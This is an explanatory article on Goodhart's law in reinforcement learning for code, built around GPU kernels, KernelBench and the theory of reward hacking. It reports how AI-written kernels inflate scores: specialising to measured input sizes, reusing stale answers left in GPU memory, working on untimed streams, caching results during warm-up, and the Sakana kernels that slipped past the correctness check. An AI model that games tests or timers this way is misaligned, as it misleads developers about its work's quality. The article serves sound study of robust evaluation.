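# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning for code: test scores and performance on held-out distributions

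## Training on tests, GPU kernels and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It comes from monetary economics, but it applies almost directly to language models that write code. Developers train and select these models using automatic tests. A computer runs each program the model writes and counts the tests it passes or times how fast it runs. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs that score well. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward. Developers want true quality, which is how well a program does what its users need, over all the inputs they will give it. The proxy reward and true quality often rise together, but more training can also raise the score without making the programs better.

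Writing GPU kernels is a good task for observing Goodhart's law. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, in parallel on a graphics processor. It has to be both correct and fast. Correctness can't improve once the kernel passes every test, but speed has no obvious limit, so there is still pressure to raise the score after the answers are right.

### The training loop

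Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Nobody shows the model a correct answer. The model produces attempts, and training shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. For code, one round runs like this:

1. The trainer gives the model a task and samples several programs for it.
2. A harness, the code that compiles, runs, checks and times a submitted program, executes each one.
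3. The trainer turns the harness's results into one number per program, the reward.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's weights so that programs above their group's average become more likely and programs below it less likely.

A common method for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate what score to expect. The critic is typically as large as the model in training, and GRPO does without it by using the group's own scores as the baseline, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. If rᵢ is the reward of program i, its advantage is

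Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Some versions, such as the one in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026), leave out the division.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) used this method to train a model that writes kernels, at first with 16 samples per task and a single attempt each. An incorrect kernel scored 0. A correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a reference implementation divided by that of the new kernel. For example, a group of four might contain one kernel that gives wrong answers (0), one that is correct but runs at half the reference's speed (0.8), one that matches the reference's speed (1.3) and one that is twice as fast (2.3). The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation about 0.83, so the advantages are roughly −1.32, −0.36, +0.24 and +1.44. The update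 pushes hardest towards the fastest kernel. It also pushes away from the slow one, although that kernel is correct.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model becomes more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others. The advantage is calculated only from the scores, so the kernel that scored 2.3 gets +1.44 even if it reached that score in a way no user would want. Standard GRPO also gives every token of a program the same advantage, as *Ockhamareto* (2026) points out, so the update reinforces the whole text of a high-scoring program, including whatever line raised its score.

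When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task reward. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) explains this for groups of eight. The model must therefore already succeed some of the time, and Baronio and colleagues chose a stronger base model for that reason. Most versions of GRPO also limit how the model changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference model. Baronio and colleagues kept the clipping but set the penalty to zero so that the model could move freely. These limits affect how far and how fast the model changes, not whether the score rewards the right behavior.

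### Why tests serve as the reward

Running a program gives objective feedback without requiring developers to train another model to judge it, which *Ockhamareto* names as the main attraction for code. The feedback usually comes from unit tests, short checks that each run the program on one input and compare the result with the expected one. The reward can then be the fraction of tests passed. *InterWebCoder* (2026) uses a similar reward for interactive web pages. A script runs a list of functional checks in a controlled browser, and the reward combines the fraction passed with a visual score. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on rule-based rewards that included code execution.

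A test suite covers a finite list of inputs, but users want correct behaviour on far more inputs than any list can hold. A single 256 by 256 matrix of 32-bit numbers has about two million bits, so it has 2 to the power of about two million possible values. Proof can't replace testing in general, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note this in *KernelBench*, and it follows from Turing's halting problem. In practice, people run both programs on random inputs and compare the outputs. A test score is therefore an estimate based on a sample of the behaviour users want. The estimate can be very good for a program written without regard to the sample, but training breaks that condition because it selects programs by how they do on the sample.

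### GPU kernels and KernelBench

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a kernel is the code that each thread runs on its own piece of the data. Programmers write kernels in CUDA for Nvidia chips, in Metal for Apple chips, or in higher-level languages such as Triton. *DRTriton* (2026) uses the same group-average update to train a model for Triton. Ouyang and colleagues give a CUDA example that multiplies two matrices to produce a 256 by 256 result. Each thread computes one entry, which takes 131,072 multiplications and additions, and the threads are grouped in blocks of 16 by 16.

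Because 256 is a multiple of 16, the blocks cover the result with no extra threads. The kernel also includes a line that stops any thread beyond the edge from writing. Without that line, the kernel would still pass every test at 256 by 256, but at 250 by 250 the extra threads would overwrite other entries or write outside the array.

Speeding up a GPU kernel mostly means moving less data and doing less work. A GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory, so it helps to fuse several operations into one kernel that loads the data once. Sometimes a better algorithm also helps. In one task, multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, a model wrote a kernel that scales each row instead of loading all the zeros, and it ran 13 times as fast as the reference. Models have few examples of such code to learn from, since CUDA makes up only 0.073% of the code collection The Stack v1.2, according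 to Ouyang and colleagues. This is one reason to train models by scoring their attempts rather than by having them imitate examples.

To check correctness, the harness runs the new kernel and a reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The reference is usually a few lines of PyTorch, the machine learning library. Computers round after each floating-point operation, and a parallel kernel adds numbers in a different order from the reference, so the last digits differ even when both are right. The harness therefore accepts any output within a tolerance. In one of the suites used in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), a Fourier transform passes if its largest error is at most 0.001 plus 0.001 times the largest value in the reference output. Integer tasks such as cryptography need no tolerance, so Gallego's harness requires every bit to match. Tightening a tolerance can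 reject good kernels, while loosening it can let through kernels that compute something slightly different.

Ouyang and colleagues run each program three times to warm up, then time 100 runs using markers on the GPU that record when the work starts and ends. They take the mean and report that the standard deviation across runs stays under 3% of it. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the new kernel's, so a kernel that takes 1 millisecond when the reference takes 2 has a speedup of 2.

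A kernel's measured speedup depends on the baseline and the hardware. Ouyang and colleagues found that kernels from DeepSeek-R1 ran faster than PyTorch's default mode on 12% of the simplest tasks and faster than its compiled mode on 38% of them. Compiled mode was easier to beat because it adds a runtime overhead that is large relative to small operations. On a harder set, R1's kernels beat the default mode on 36% of tasks on one Nvidia GPU and 47% on another.

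These figures come from KernelBench itself, the benchmark on which Baronio and colleagues trained. It has 250 tasks in three levels:

- Level 1 (100 tasks) has single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution.
- Level 2 (100 tasks) has short sequences of operations that a kernel could fuse.
- Level 3 (50 tasks) has whole neural-network architectures, such as AlexNet.

Each task supplies the PyTorch reference and a function that generates inputs, and the model must return a replacement that gives the same outputs in less time. The headline metric, fast_p, is the fraction of tasks on which the kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p:

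fast_p = (1/N) × (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speedup > p), where N is the number of tasks.

With p at 0, fast_p is the rate of correct kernels. With p at 1, it is the share of kernels that are both correct and faster than the reference, and a higher p requires a larger speedup. In February 2025, the best models averaged a fast_1 below 20% with a single attempt. After ten rounds of feedback consisting of compiler errors, test results and timing profiles, DeepSeek-R1's fast_1 on Level 2 rose from 36% to 72%, counting the best kernel from any round. A harness's output can evidently steer a model towards a higher score without any training.

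Each task has one fixed configuration of sizes, data type, parameters and kind of input data. The correctness check draws five random inputs that differ in their values but not their shapes. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the configuration because the best kernel for an operation depends on the size and type of its data, so a task that left these open would have no single best answer. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) recounts how several groups later found weaknesses in the correctness tests. The benchmark's makers changed problem sizes and added other input distributions in the Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*.

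### The law and its two wordings

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A central bank that notices a steady relation between two economic quantities may try to control one through the other, and doing so can break the relation. Goodhart (2006) used the same wording when he asked whether the law could explain the euro area's experience with inflation. He seems to have been surprised by how well known the law became. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for a throwaway line in a speech than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

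Most people quote a shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about audit in British universities. She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had generalised Goodhart's remark to systems of accountability a year earlier. In her example of examinations, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

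In code, the regularity is that programs that pass more tests tend to be better, and training puts pressure on it. Goodhart wrote that a regularity under pressure will "tend to" collapse, which fits code better than Strathern's claim that a measure "ceases" to be good once it becomes a target. For example, the kernel that skipped the zeros in a diagonal matrix raised its score 13-fold and was a better program. Later writers have separated several mechanisms behind the law and given some of them a mathematical form. The law is a reason to doubt a score under pressure, but it can't be used to determine how much of a particular gain is real. That requires running the program on something other than the tests that were used to select it.

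### Visible tests, fresh draws and shifted inputs

In Gallego's experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote a GPU kernel, a harness measured each rewrite, and the search kept a rewrite only if it beat the best score so far. The model's weights never changed, but programs were still selected by score, as in training. One task was a lattice Boltzmann simulation, which computes the flow of a fluid on a grid of cells. The harness measured each kernel on grids of 64 by 64, 128 by 128 and 256 by 256. The winning kernel, written by GPT-5.5, includes a fast path for grids exactly 256 cells wide and a general path for sizes it does not recognise. Gallego calls it fingerprinting when a program's behaviour depends on recognising the configurations that the harness measures.

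**Visible tests** are those whose results feed back into training or search. Here they are the three measured grids. The kernel scored 1.33 times as high on them as the kernel the search started from.

**Fresh draws from the same distribution** would be the same three grids with new numbers in the cells. The kernel's path depends on the grid's width, not its contents, so the kernel should keep its 1.33. A kernel that had stored the right outputs for one set of inputs would fail on the new numbers.

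**A shifted distribution** has a different range or mix of inputs, and tests drawn from it are out-of-distribution. Gallego held out a 192 by 192 grid from the search. The kernel still gave correct answers on that grid, but its speedup over the starting kernel was 1.01, so almost all of the gain was lost.

The 192 by 192 grid was a held-out test, meaning that its result was never used in training or search. The difference between 1.33 and 1.01 is the held-out gap. It comes from one search on one Apple M1 Pro, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

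Let Y(c, x) be the score of program c on test x, where x includes both the configuration and the data. The visible score is the average of Y(c, x) over the N visible tests. The score on fresh draws estimates the expected value of Y(c, x) when x comes from P, the distribution the visible tests were drawn from. The out-of-distribution score estimates the same quantity under another distribution, Q. A program can score lower on P than on the visible tests because it fitted those particular tests, and it can score lower on Q than on P because it fitted the range of those tests.

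The boundary between P and Q is partly a matter of choice. If P means "grids of width 64, 128 or 256", then a grid of width 192 lies outside it. If P means "any grid a physicist might simulate", then 192 is an ordinary fresh draw from P, and the three measured sizes were a poor sample. The choice depends on what the users need, which can't be determined by measuring the kernel. For someone who only runs the three measured sizes, the fast path is simply an improvement.

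The distinction also limits what KernelBench's original check can establish. To test whether five random inputs were enough, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and then on 100 inputs. Each kernel got the same verdict both times: 50 passed on every input, 19 gave wrong values on every input, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape. This is good evidence about fresh draws, at least for kernels from models that weren't trained against the check. But all the inputs for a task had the same shape, so the 256 by 256 matrix kernel without its edge check would have passed on all 100.

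## Why raising a test score can stop improving the program

Any measured score is true quality plus an error. If M is the proxy reward, G is true quality and E is the difference between them, then

M = G + E.

In Gallego's experiments, the lattice Boltzmann kernel had a measured score M of 1.33. For someone who needs grids like the held-out one, its actual performance G was 1.01, so the error E was 0.32. The harness reports only M. Since M is the sum of G and E, a search that keeps the kernel with the highest M favours kernels with a high E as well as those with a high G. E can therefore average zero over all the kernels a model writes and still average well above zero among the kernels the search keeps.

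Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which G and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution. A program that scores m has an expected true quality of

mean of G + (m − mean of M) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)).

Suppose the true speedups of a model's kernels have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. True speedup then accounts for 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 of the variance in measured speedup, so a kernel that measures 0.5 above average is probably about 0.4 above average. Selecting kernels by score still helps here because true quality rises with the score, though more slowly, and a developer could correct for the difference by reducing each score's distance from the average by a fifth. Selection does more harm when the errors are rare, large and concentrated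 in poor kernels.

### Eight kernels scored twice

In this constructed example, a model samples eight correct kernels for one task. Seven have speedups of 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4 on every size. The eighth has a speedup of 3.0 on the sizes the harness uses but 0.9 on all others. The table gives each kernel's GRPO advantage, calculated first from the measured speedups and then from the speedups users would get on the other sizes.

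| Kernel | Measured speedup | Advantage | True speedup | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | −0.60 | 1.0 | −0.77 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.1 | −0.44 | 1.1 | −0.09 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.2 | −0.28 | 1.2 | +0.60 |
| 7 | 1.4 | +0.04 | 1.4 | +1.98 |
| 8 | 3.0 | +2.60 | 0.9 | −1.46 |

The measured speedups average 1.375, and only kernels 7 and 8 beat that. The update pushes towards kernel 8 65 times as hard as towards kernel 7, which is actually the fastest, and pushes away from the other six. The true speedups average 1.1125. With those, the update would push hardest towards kernel 7, less hard towards kernels 5 and 6, and hardest away from kernel 8. Adding the 0.3 that Baronio and colleagues gave for correctness wouldn't change either update, because it raises every score and the average equally.

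Measured and true speedup agree perfectly for the first seven kernels, but including the eighth lowers their correlation to about −0.38. If training continued until the model wrote only kernels like the eighth, the average measured speedup would rise from 1.375 to 3.0, while the average true speedup would fall from 1.11 to 0.9, which is slower than the reference.

Even so, kernel 8 would finish sooner than kernel 7 for a user whose reference program spends more than about 51% of its running time on the measured sizes. The update's ranking of kernel 8 above kernel 7 would then be correct, but its treatment of kernels 5 and 6 would still be wrong.

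### Four ways the score and the goal come apart

The eighth kernel is an example of only one kind of error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimisation can break the relation between a measure and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise, as in the formula above. For kernels, the obvious source of noise is timing. If 100 kernels are equally fast and each timing has an independent error of 1%, the kernel with the best timing will appear about 2.5% faster than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem. It is also the mildest of the four types. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayes' rule is enough to correct for it, which here means reducing a high score by the amount that noise usually contributes. A developer can also time the winner again, since the new timing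 has a new error. Gallego's threshold for a win, a speedup of at least 1.05 over the starting kernel, leaves some room for noise of this size.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches programs unlike those for which the measure was a good guide. One of Gallego's tasks sorts numbers into buckets as part of a cryptographic calculation. The search timed kernels on uniform data, which fills the buckets evenly, but the held-out data followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few values appear very often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning kernel was 6.87 times as fast as the starting kernel on uniform data and 1.02 times as fast on Zipf data, because its way of handling collisions makes threads queue at the busiest buckets. Speed on uniform data may be a fair guide for ordinary kernels, but it was a poor one for this kernel, which was fast because the data was uniform. Discounting for noise wouldn't have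 helped, since a second timing on uniform data would have given nearly the same result.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. Suppose a developer notices that fast kernels usually copy data into the GPU's fast on-chip memory, and adds a bonus for doing so. Good design had produced both the copying and the speed. A model can now earn the bonus by copying data that the kernel uses only once, which takes time and has no benefit. Such copying can fail to help in practice. For Gallego's Ising task, a simulation of magnetism, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that copied a five-entry table into fast memory. The kernel won because of its gain on the smallest measured grid, although it ran at 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on both larger ones. In the most direct form of causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation,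 someone changes the measurement itself, like a teacher who alters test scores.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, which raises the measure through a factor that whoever offered the reward overlooked or assumed was constant. One form is the cobra effect, named after the story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. In Gallego's task on sumcheck, a step in some cryptographic proofs, one such factor was the degree of a polynomial, which was 2 in every measured configuration. Opus 4.7 added a fast path for degree 2 and called it "the benchmark case" in its response. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one, which had degree 3.

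Nobody had prompted the model to game the benchmark, and Gallego argues that selection by score produces such code without any intent. "Adversarial" may therefore be the wrong word, depending on whether one regards the model as an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories overlap in practice, but the categories still help in choosing a remedy. For example, longer timing runs reduce regressional error but don't change the degree-2 kernel's 8.14.

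### Quality that stalls and quality that falls

True quality can stall or fall while the test score climbs. If it stalls, further training wastes money, but the latest model is no worse than earlier ones. If it falls, developers have to work out which earlier model was best.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and the strong Goodhart's law. They also start from M = G + E, with G and E independent, and study how G changes as selection by M keeps a smaller top fraction. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

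- With normal errors and a normal goal, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- With exponential errors and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, true quality rises to a plateau and stays there.
- With power-law errors, whose tail is much heavier, and the same bounded goal, true quality rises and then drops back to what it was with no selection at all.

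The drop in the last case occurs because huge errors aren't very rare. A huge score therefore almost always comes from a huge error and is almost no evidence of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be with such errors. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, one can keep as few as the top 14% of candidates. Keeping only the top 1%, as a search does when it picks one kernel from a hundred, requires a correlation of 0.99995.

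The assumption that error is independent of true quality is this model's weak point for kernels. In the eight-kernel example, the worst kernel has the one large error. Fingerprinting tends to produce this pattern because effort goes into the measured path while the general path stays slow. True quality can then end up below its starting point. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and shows a case where the goal is pushed to its minimum, and faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail doesn't guarantee safety. The paper also adds a "benign" outcome, in which the score becomes uninformative among the top candidates while the goal still approaches its maximum. This happens, for instance, when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

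Gao and colleagues had measured a rise and fall back in 2022, before training on test results became common. Their language models answered written prompts, and reward models, trained to predict human preferences, scored the answers. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the truth, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. The researchers optimised answers against the small models, either by reinforcement learning or by sampling n answers and keeping the best. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as a measure of how far the answers had moved from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence), the true score followed

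d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants. A curve fitted on up to 1,000 samples correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Since normal errors can't produce a fall, Gao and colleagues blamed it mostly on extremal Goodhart. The constants don't carry over to test suites, which aren't learned models. But the same paper also describes overfitting to a finite set of samples as a case of Goodhart's law, and a test suite is a finite set of samples, one that the score can outrun further each time training reuses it.

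Many code tests return only pass or fail, and Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when correctness falls in that setting. Let p be the share of programs that pass and q the share of passing programs that are in fact wrong. The share of correct programs is then p(1 − q), provided the tests never reject a correct one. Suppose training raises p from 60% to 70%. If q rises from 10% to 20%, correct programs go from 54% to 56%. If q rises to 25% instead, they drop to 52.5%, and the reward looks exactly the same. In general, correctness falls whenever

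p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Two things affect q. First, wrong programs that pass contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all passing programs, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. Second, depending on what passing programs have in common, the changes that make correct programs more likely than failing ones may also shift the balance between correct programs and wrong ones that pass. If those changes favour the wrong ones, q rises faster. If they favour the correct ones, q can fall, so hacking doesn't always grow even though it partly reinforces itself.

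Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, however detailed, is not enough to detect the problem without other information about correctness. The record contains programs and verdicts, and it would be identical if every passing program were correct. Any alarm based on it would therefore go off just as often when nothing was wrong.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with an exactly computable true reward and trained models against deliberately weakened checkers. With one checker that padded answers could fool, the proxy score ended at 0.940 and did not reflect a modest fall in the true score, from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes.

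### What an unhackable proxy would require

A developer might hope to design a score that rules out such a fall altogether. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined when that is possible. They compare policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so for a code model it is the set of probabilities for every next token. Let J₁ be a policy's average proxy reward and J₂ its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

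J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a higher proxy reward never comes with a lower true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

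The impossibility theorem concerns larger sets of policies. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, with at least two actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the state and action. The policy set must also contain an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all the policies whose probabilities differ slightly from it. Under these conditions, if neither reward is constant over the set, the pair can be unhackable only if both rewards rank all the policies in the same order. A proxy that simplifies the goal is therefore hackable if the simplification changes the ranking. This remains true when only policies that already score well are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

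A proxy that is unhackable when the choice is one kernel out of eight can be hackable when a model writes different kernels with different probabilities. Suppose the proxy gives 1 to kernel 7 and 0 to all the others. It never ranks a worse kernel above a better one. But a model that writes kernel 7 a tenth of the time and kernel 8 otherwise gets an average proxy reward of 0.1 and an average true speedup of 0.95, while a model that always writes kernel 5 gets 0 and 1.2. The proxy ranks the first model higher even though its average speedup is lower.

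For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in that theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, usually with later steps counting for less. The correction does not affect the impossibility result. Knowing that a proxy exists is little help in practice, since the one for the eight kernels was easy to write down only because their true speedups were known.

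The theorem shows that the set contains a pair of policies in which the one with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. Training may never move from one to the other, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A neural network of fixed size also can't represent every possible policy, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. This approach seems right for code, where every test suite is hackable in the strict sense but some are much better than others.

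### How often true quality falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens along the path that training takes. It treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are the policy's visit counts. The possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward is how far it lies in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, and is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

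Training on the proxy roughly follows the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. Inside the polytope, true reward also rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and true reward may then start to fall.

A constructed example with two variables shows how true quality can rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Let x be a kernel's general speed, from 0 to 1, and y its specialisation to the measured input sizes, from 0 to 2. The proxy is x + 0.5y. True quality is x − 0.3y, because specialisation slows the kernel on other sizes. The gradients of the two functions are about 43 degrees apart. Starting from x = 0, y = 0, steepest ascent on the proxy leads to x = 1, y = 0.5, where the proxy is 1.25 and true quality is 0.85. Since x is now at its maximum, only more specialisation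 can raise the proxy. At y = 2, the proxy is 2.0 and true quality has fallen to 0.4.

If specialisation did a little good, so that true quality was x + 0.1y, the angle between the two rewards would be about 21 degrees, and true quality would keep rising, from 1.05 at the turn to 1.2 at the end. True quality can fall only if this angle exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face, which is about 27 degrees here. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular shrinks as the route goes on, which explains why more optimisation makes a fall more likely.

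To measure the size of a fall, they rescale each reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true reward reached during optimisation minus the true reward at the end. In the two-axis example, true quality ranges from −0.6 to 1, so the fall from 0.85 to 0.4 gives a normalised drop height of 0.45 / 1.6, or about 0.28.

They then ran the experiment on grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments, using proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated. More optimisation lowered the true reward at some point in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so the effect was common but did not occur in most cases. That percentage shouldn't be applied to code models, because it depends on the mix of proxies and the largest random environments had only 512 states. Models trained on kernel speed are better evidence for kernels.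 Most of the wins in Gallego's searches carried over to the held-out configurations, which is at least consistent with the finding that more optimisation usually doesn't lower the true reward.

The geometry also suggests when to stop optimizing. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, optimization should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the two-axis example, that threshold is about 0.77. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit on the first stretch and 0.5 along the face, so optimization stops at the turn, where true quality peaks at 0.85.

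In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, this rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall. If specialisation had done a little good, the same rule would have stopped at 1.05 and missed 1.2. If θ is set too low, true reward can fall as far as it would have without the rule. Nobody knows the angle for a test suite in advance. Karwowski and colleagues note that one can estimate it by evaluating the true reward in a way that takes more resources, which for kernels means running them on configurations that training never used.

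## How kernels pass the checks without doing the work well

Running a kernel on configurations not used in training can expose an inflated score, but only if the harness measures those configurations properly. The measured speedup also depends on how the task is defined and which inputs the harness supplies. If the measurement, the task definition or the inputs are faulty, a kernel can pass every check and score a large speedup without computing anything useful, and sometimes without doing any computation.

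### Answers left in memory

The harness compares the reference's output with the new kernel's, and each is stored in a block of GPU memory. A GPU doesn't usually wipe a block when a program releases it. If the harness runs the reference first and then releases its output, the new kernel may get the same block for its own output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that does nothing then passes the comparison, and its speedup is enormous because it finishes almost instantly. The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists these empty kernels among the common faults it has seen on KernelBench, alongside programs that call PyTorch's own operators instead of a new kernel.

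The comparison shows only that the answer is in the memory block, not that the kernel computed it. Running the new kernel before the reference would fix this, because the answer would not be in memory yet. Running the two in separate processes would also help. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores kernels against the limits of the hardware, isolates submissions in a separate process.

A kernel can also pass while its output depends on whatever happens to be in memory. The company Wafer had an agent write a kernel for a KernelBench task that combines a linear layer, dropout and a softmax. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), the kernel was measured at 104.89 times the speed of PyTorch while reading arbitrary data from memory. It passed every check until Wafer added a determinism check, which runs a kernel again on the same inputs and rejects it if the output changes.

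### Timers that miss the work

A kernel can appear fast by running its work on a GPU stream that the harness doesn't time. A stream is a queue of work, and the GPU can run several at once. The CPU adds work to a stream and carries on without waiting for it to finish. The harness times a kernel with markers in one stream, so if the program does its work in another, the harness records almost no time. The work has usually finished by the time the harness compares the outputs, so they are still correct. *SOL-ExecBench* therefore checks for work on other streams.

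A program can also get a misleadingly fast time by storing its answer. A timing harness repeats the same computation many times, and the first few runs are an untimed warm-up. If every run uses the same inputs, the program can compute the answer during the first warm-up run and look it up in the timed runs. If the computation takes 30 ms and the lookup takes 0.01 ms, the harness will measure 0.01 ms, which is 3,000 times too fast.

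In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, a competitor describes a task to compute eigendecompositions, which break a matrix down into directions and scale factors. One of the competitor's programs returned a decomposition it had stored before the timer started. It was timed at 1.203 ms and briefly took first place. The fastest version that stored nothing took 29.932 ms, about 25 times as long. The stored output was correct and passed every numerical check, so a stricter comparison of outputs would not have caught the fault.

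*SOL-ExecBench* sorts faults into three kinds: stored results, work that runs outside the timed stream, and tampering with the measurement environment. Its harness copies the inputs between runs and checks correctness on several sets of random inputs. Before every timed run, it also clears a 256 MB buffer to empty the GPU's L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares. Otherwise, data from one run can stay in the cache for the next, making even a kernel that does all the work look faster than it would be inside a larger program.

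Even when nobody is exploiting it, a timer can measure mostly the overhead of starting a kernel, which takes a few microseconds however little work the kernel does. In the first version of KernelBench, dozens of tasks in Levels 1 and 2 finished in microseconds on an Nvidia H100. One of them, the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 13 microseconds. Suppose 8 of those were overhead. A kernel that did the remaining 5 microseconds of work in half the time would take 10.5 microseconds in total, a measured speedup of 1.24 instead of 2. A search for faster kernels would then gain more from trimming the overhead than from improving the computation.

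For version 0.1, the Scaling Intelligence Lab resized these tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms. The ReLU task now takes 6.97 ms, so 8 microseconds of overhead would be about 0.1% of that time.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that writes and speeds up CUDA kernels without human help, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). Language models first translated each of the 250 KernelBench tasks from PyTorch into CUDA. The system then searched for faster versions in ten rounds of four kernels per task. Each round's prompts included up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest. As in Gallego's experiments, selection by score could favor kernels that exploited the harness, even without any training.

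In its announcement, Sakana claimed speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's native and compiled kernels (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*). On the web page for their kernel collection, Lange and colleagues reported speedups of 381x for instance normalisation and 147x for multiplication by a lower-triangular matrix. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was much smaller, at 1.34x.

After Sakana published the kernels, a Twitter user, @main_horse, tested some and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reported that other outside testers could not reproduce the speedups either. Sakana had already thrown out some early results because kernels had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, so it knew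 about this type of fault but had not removed every instance of it.

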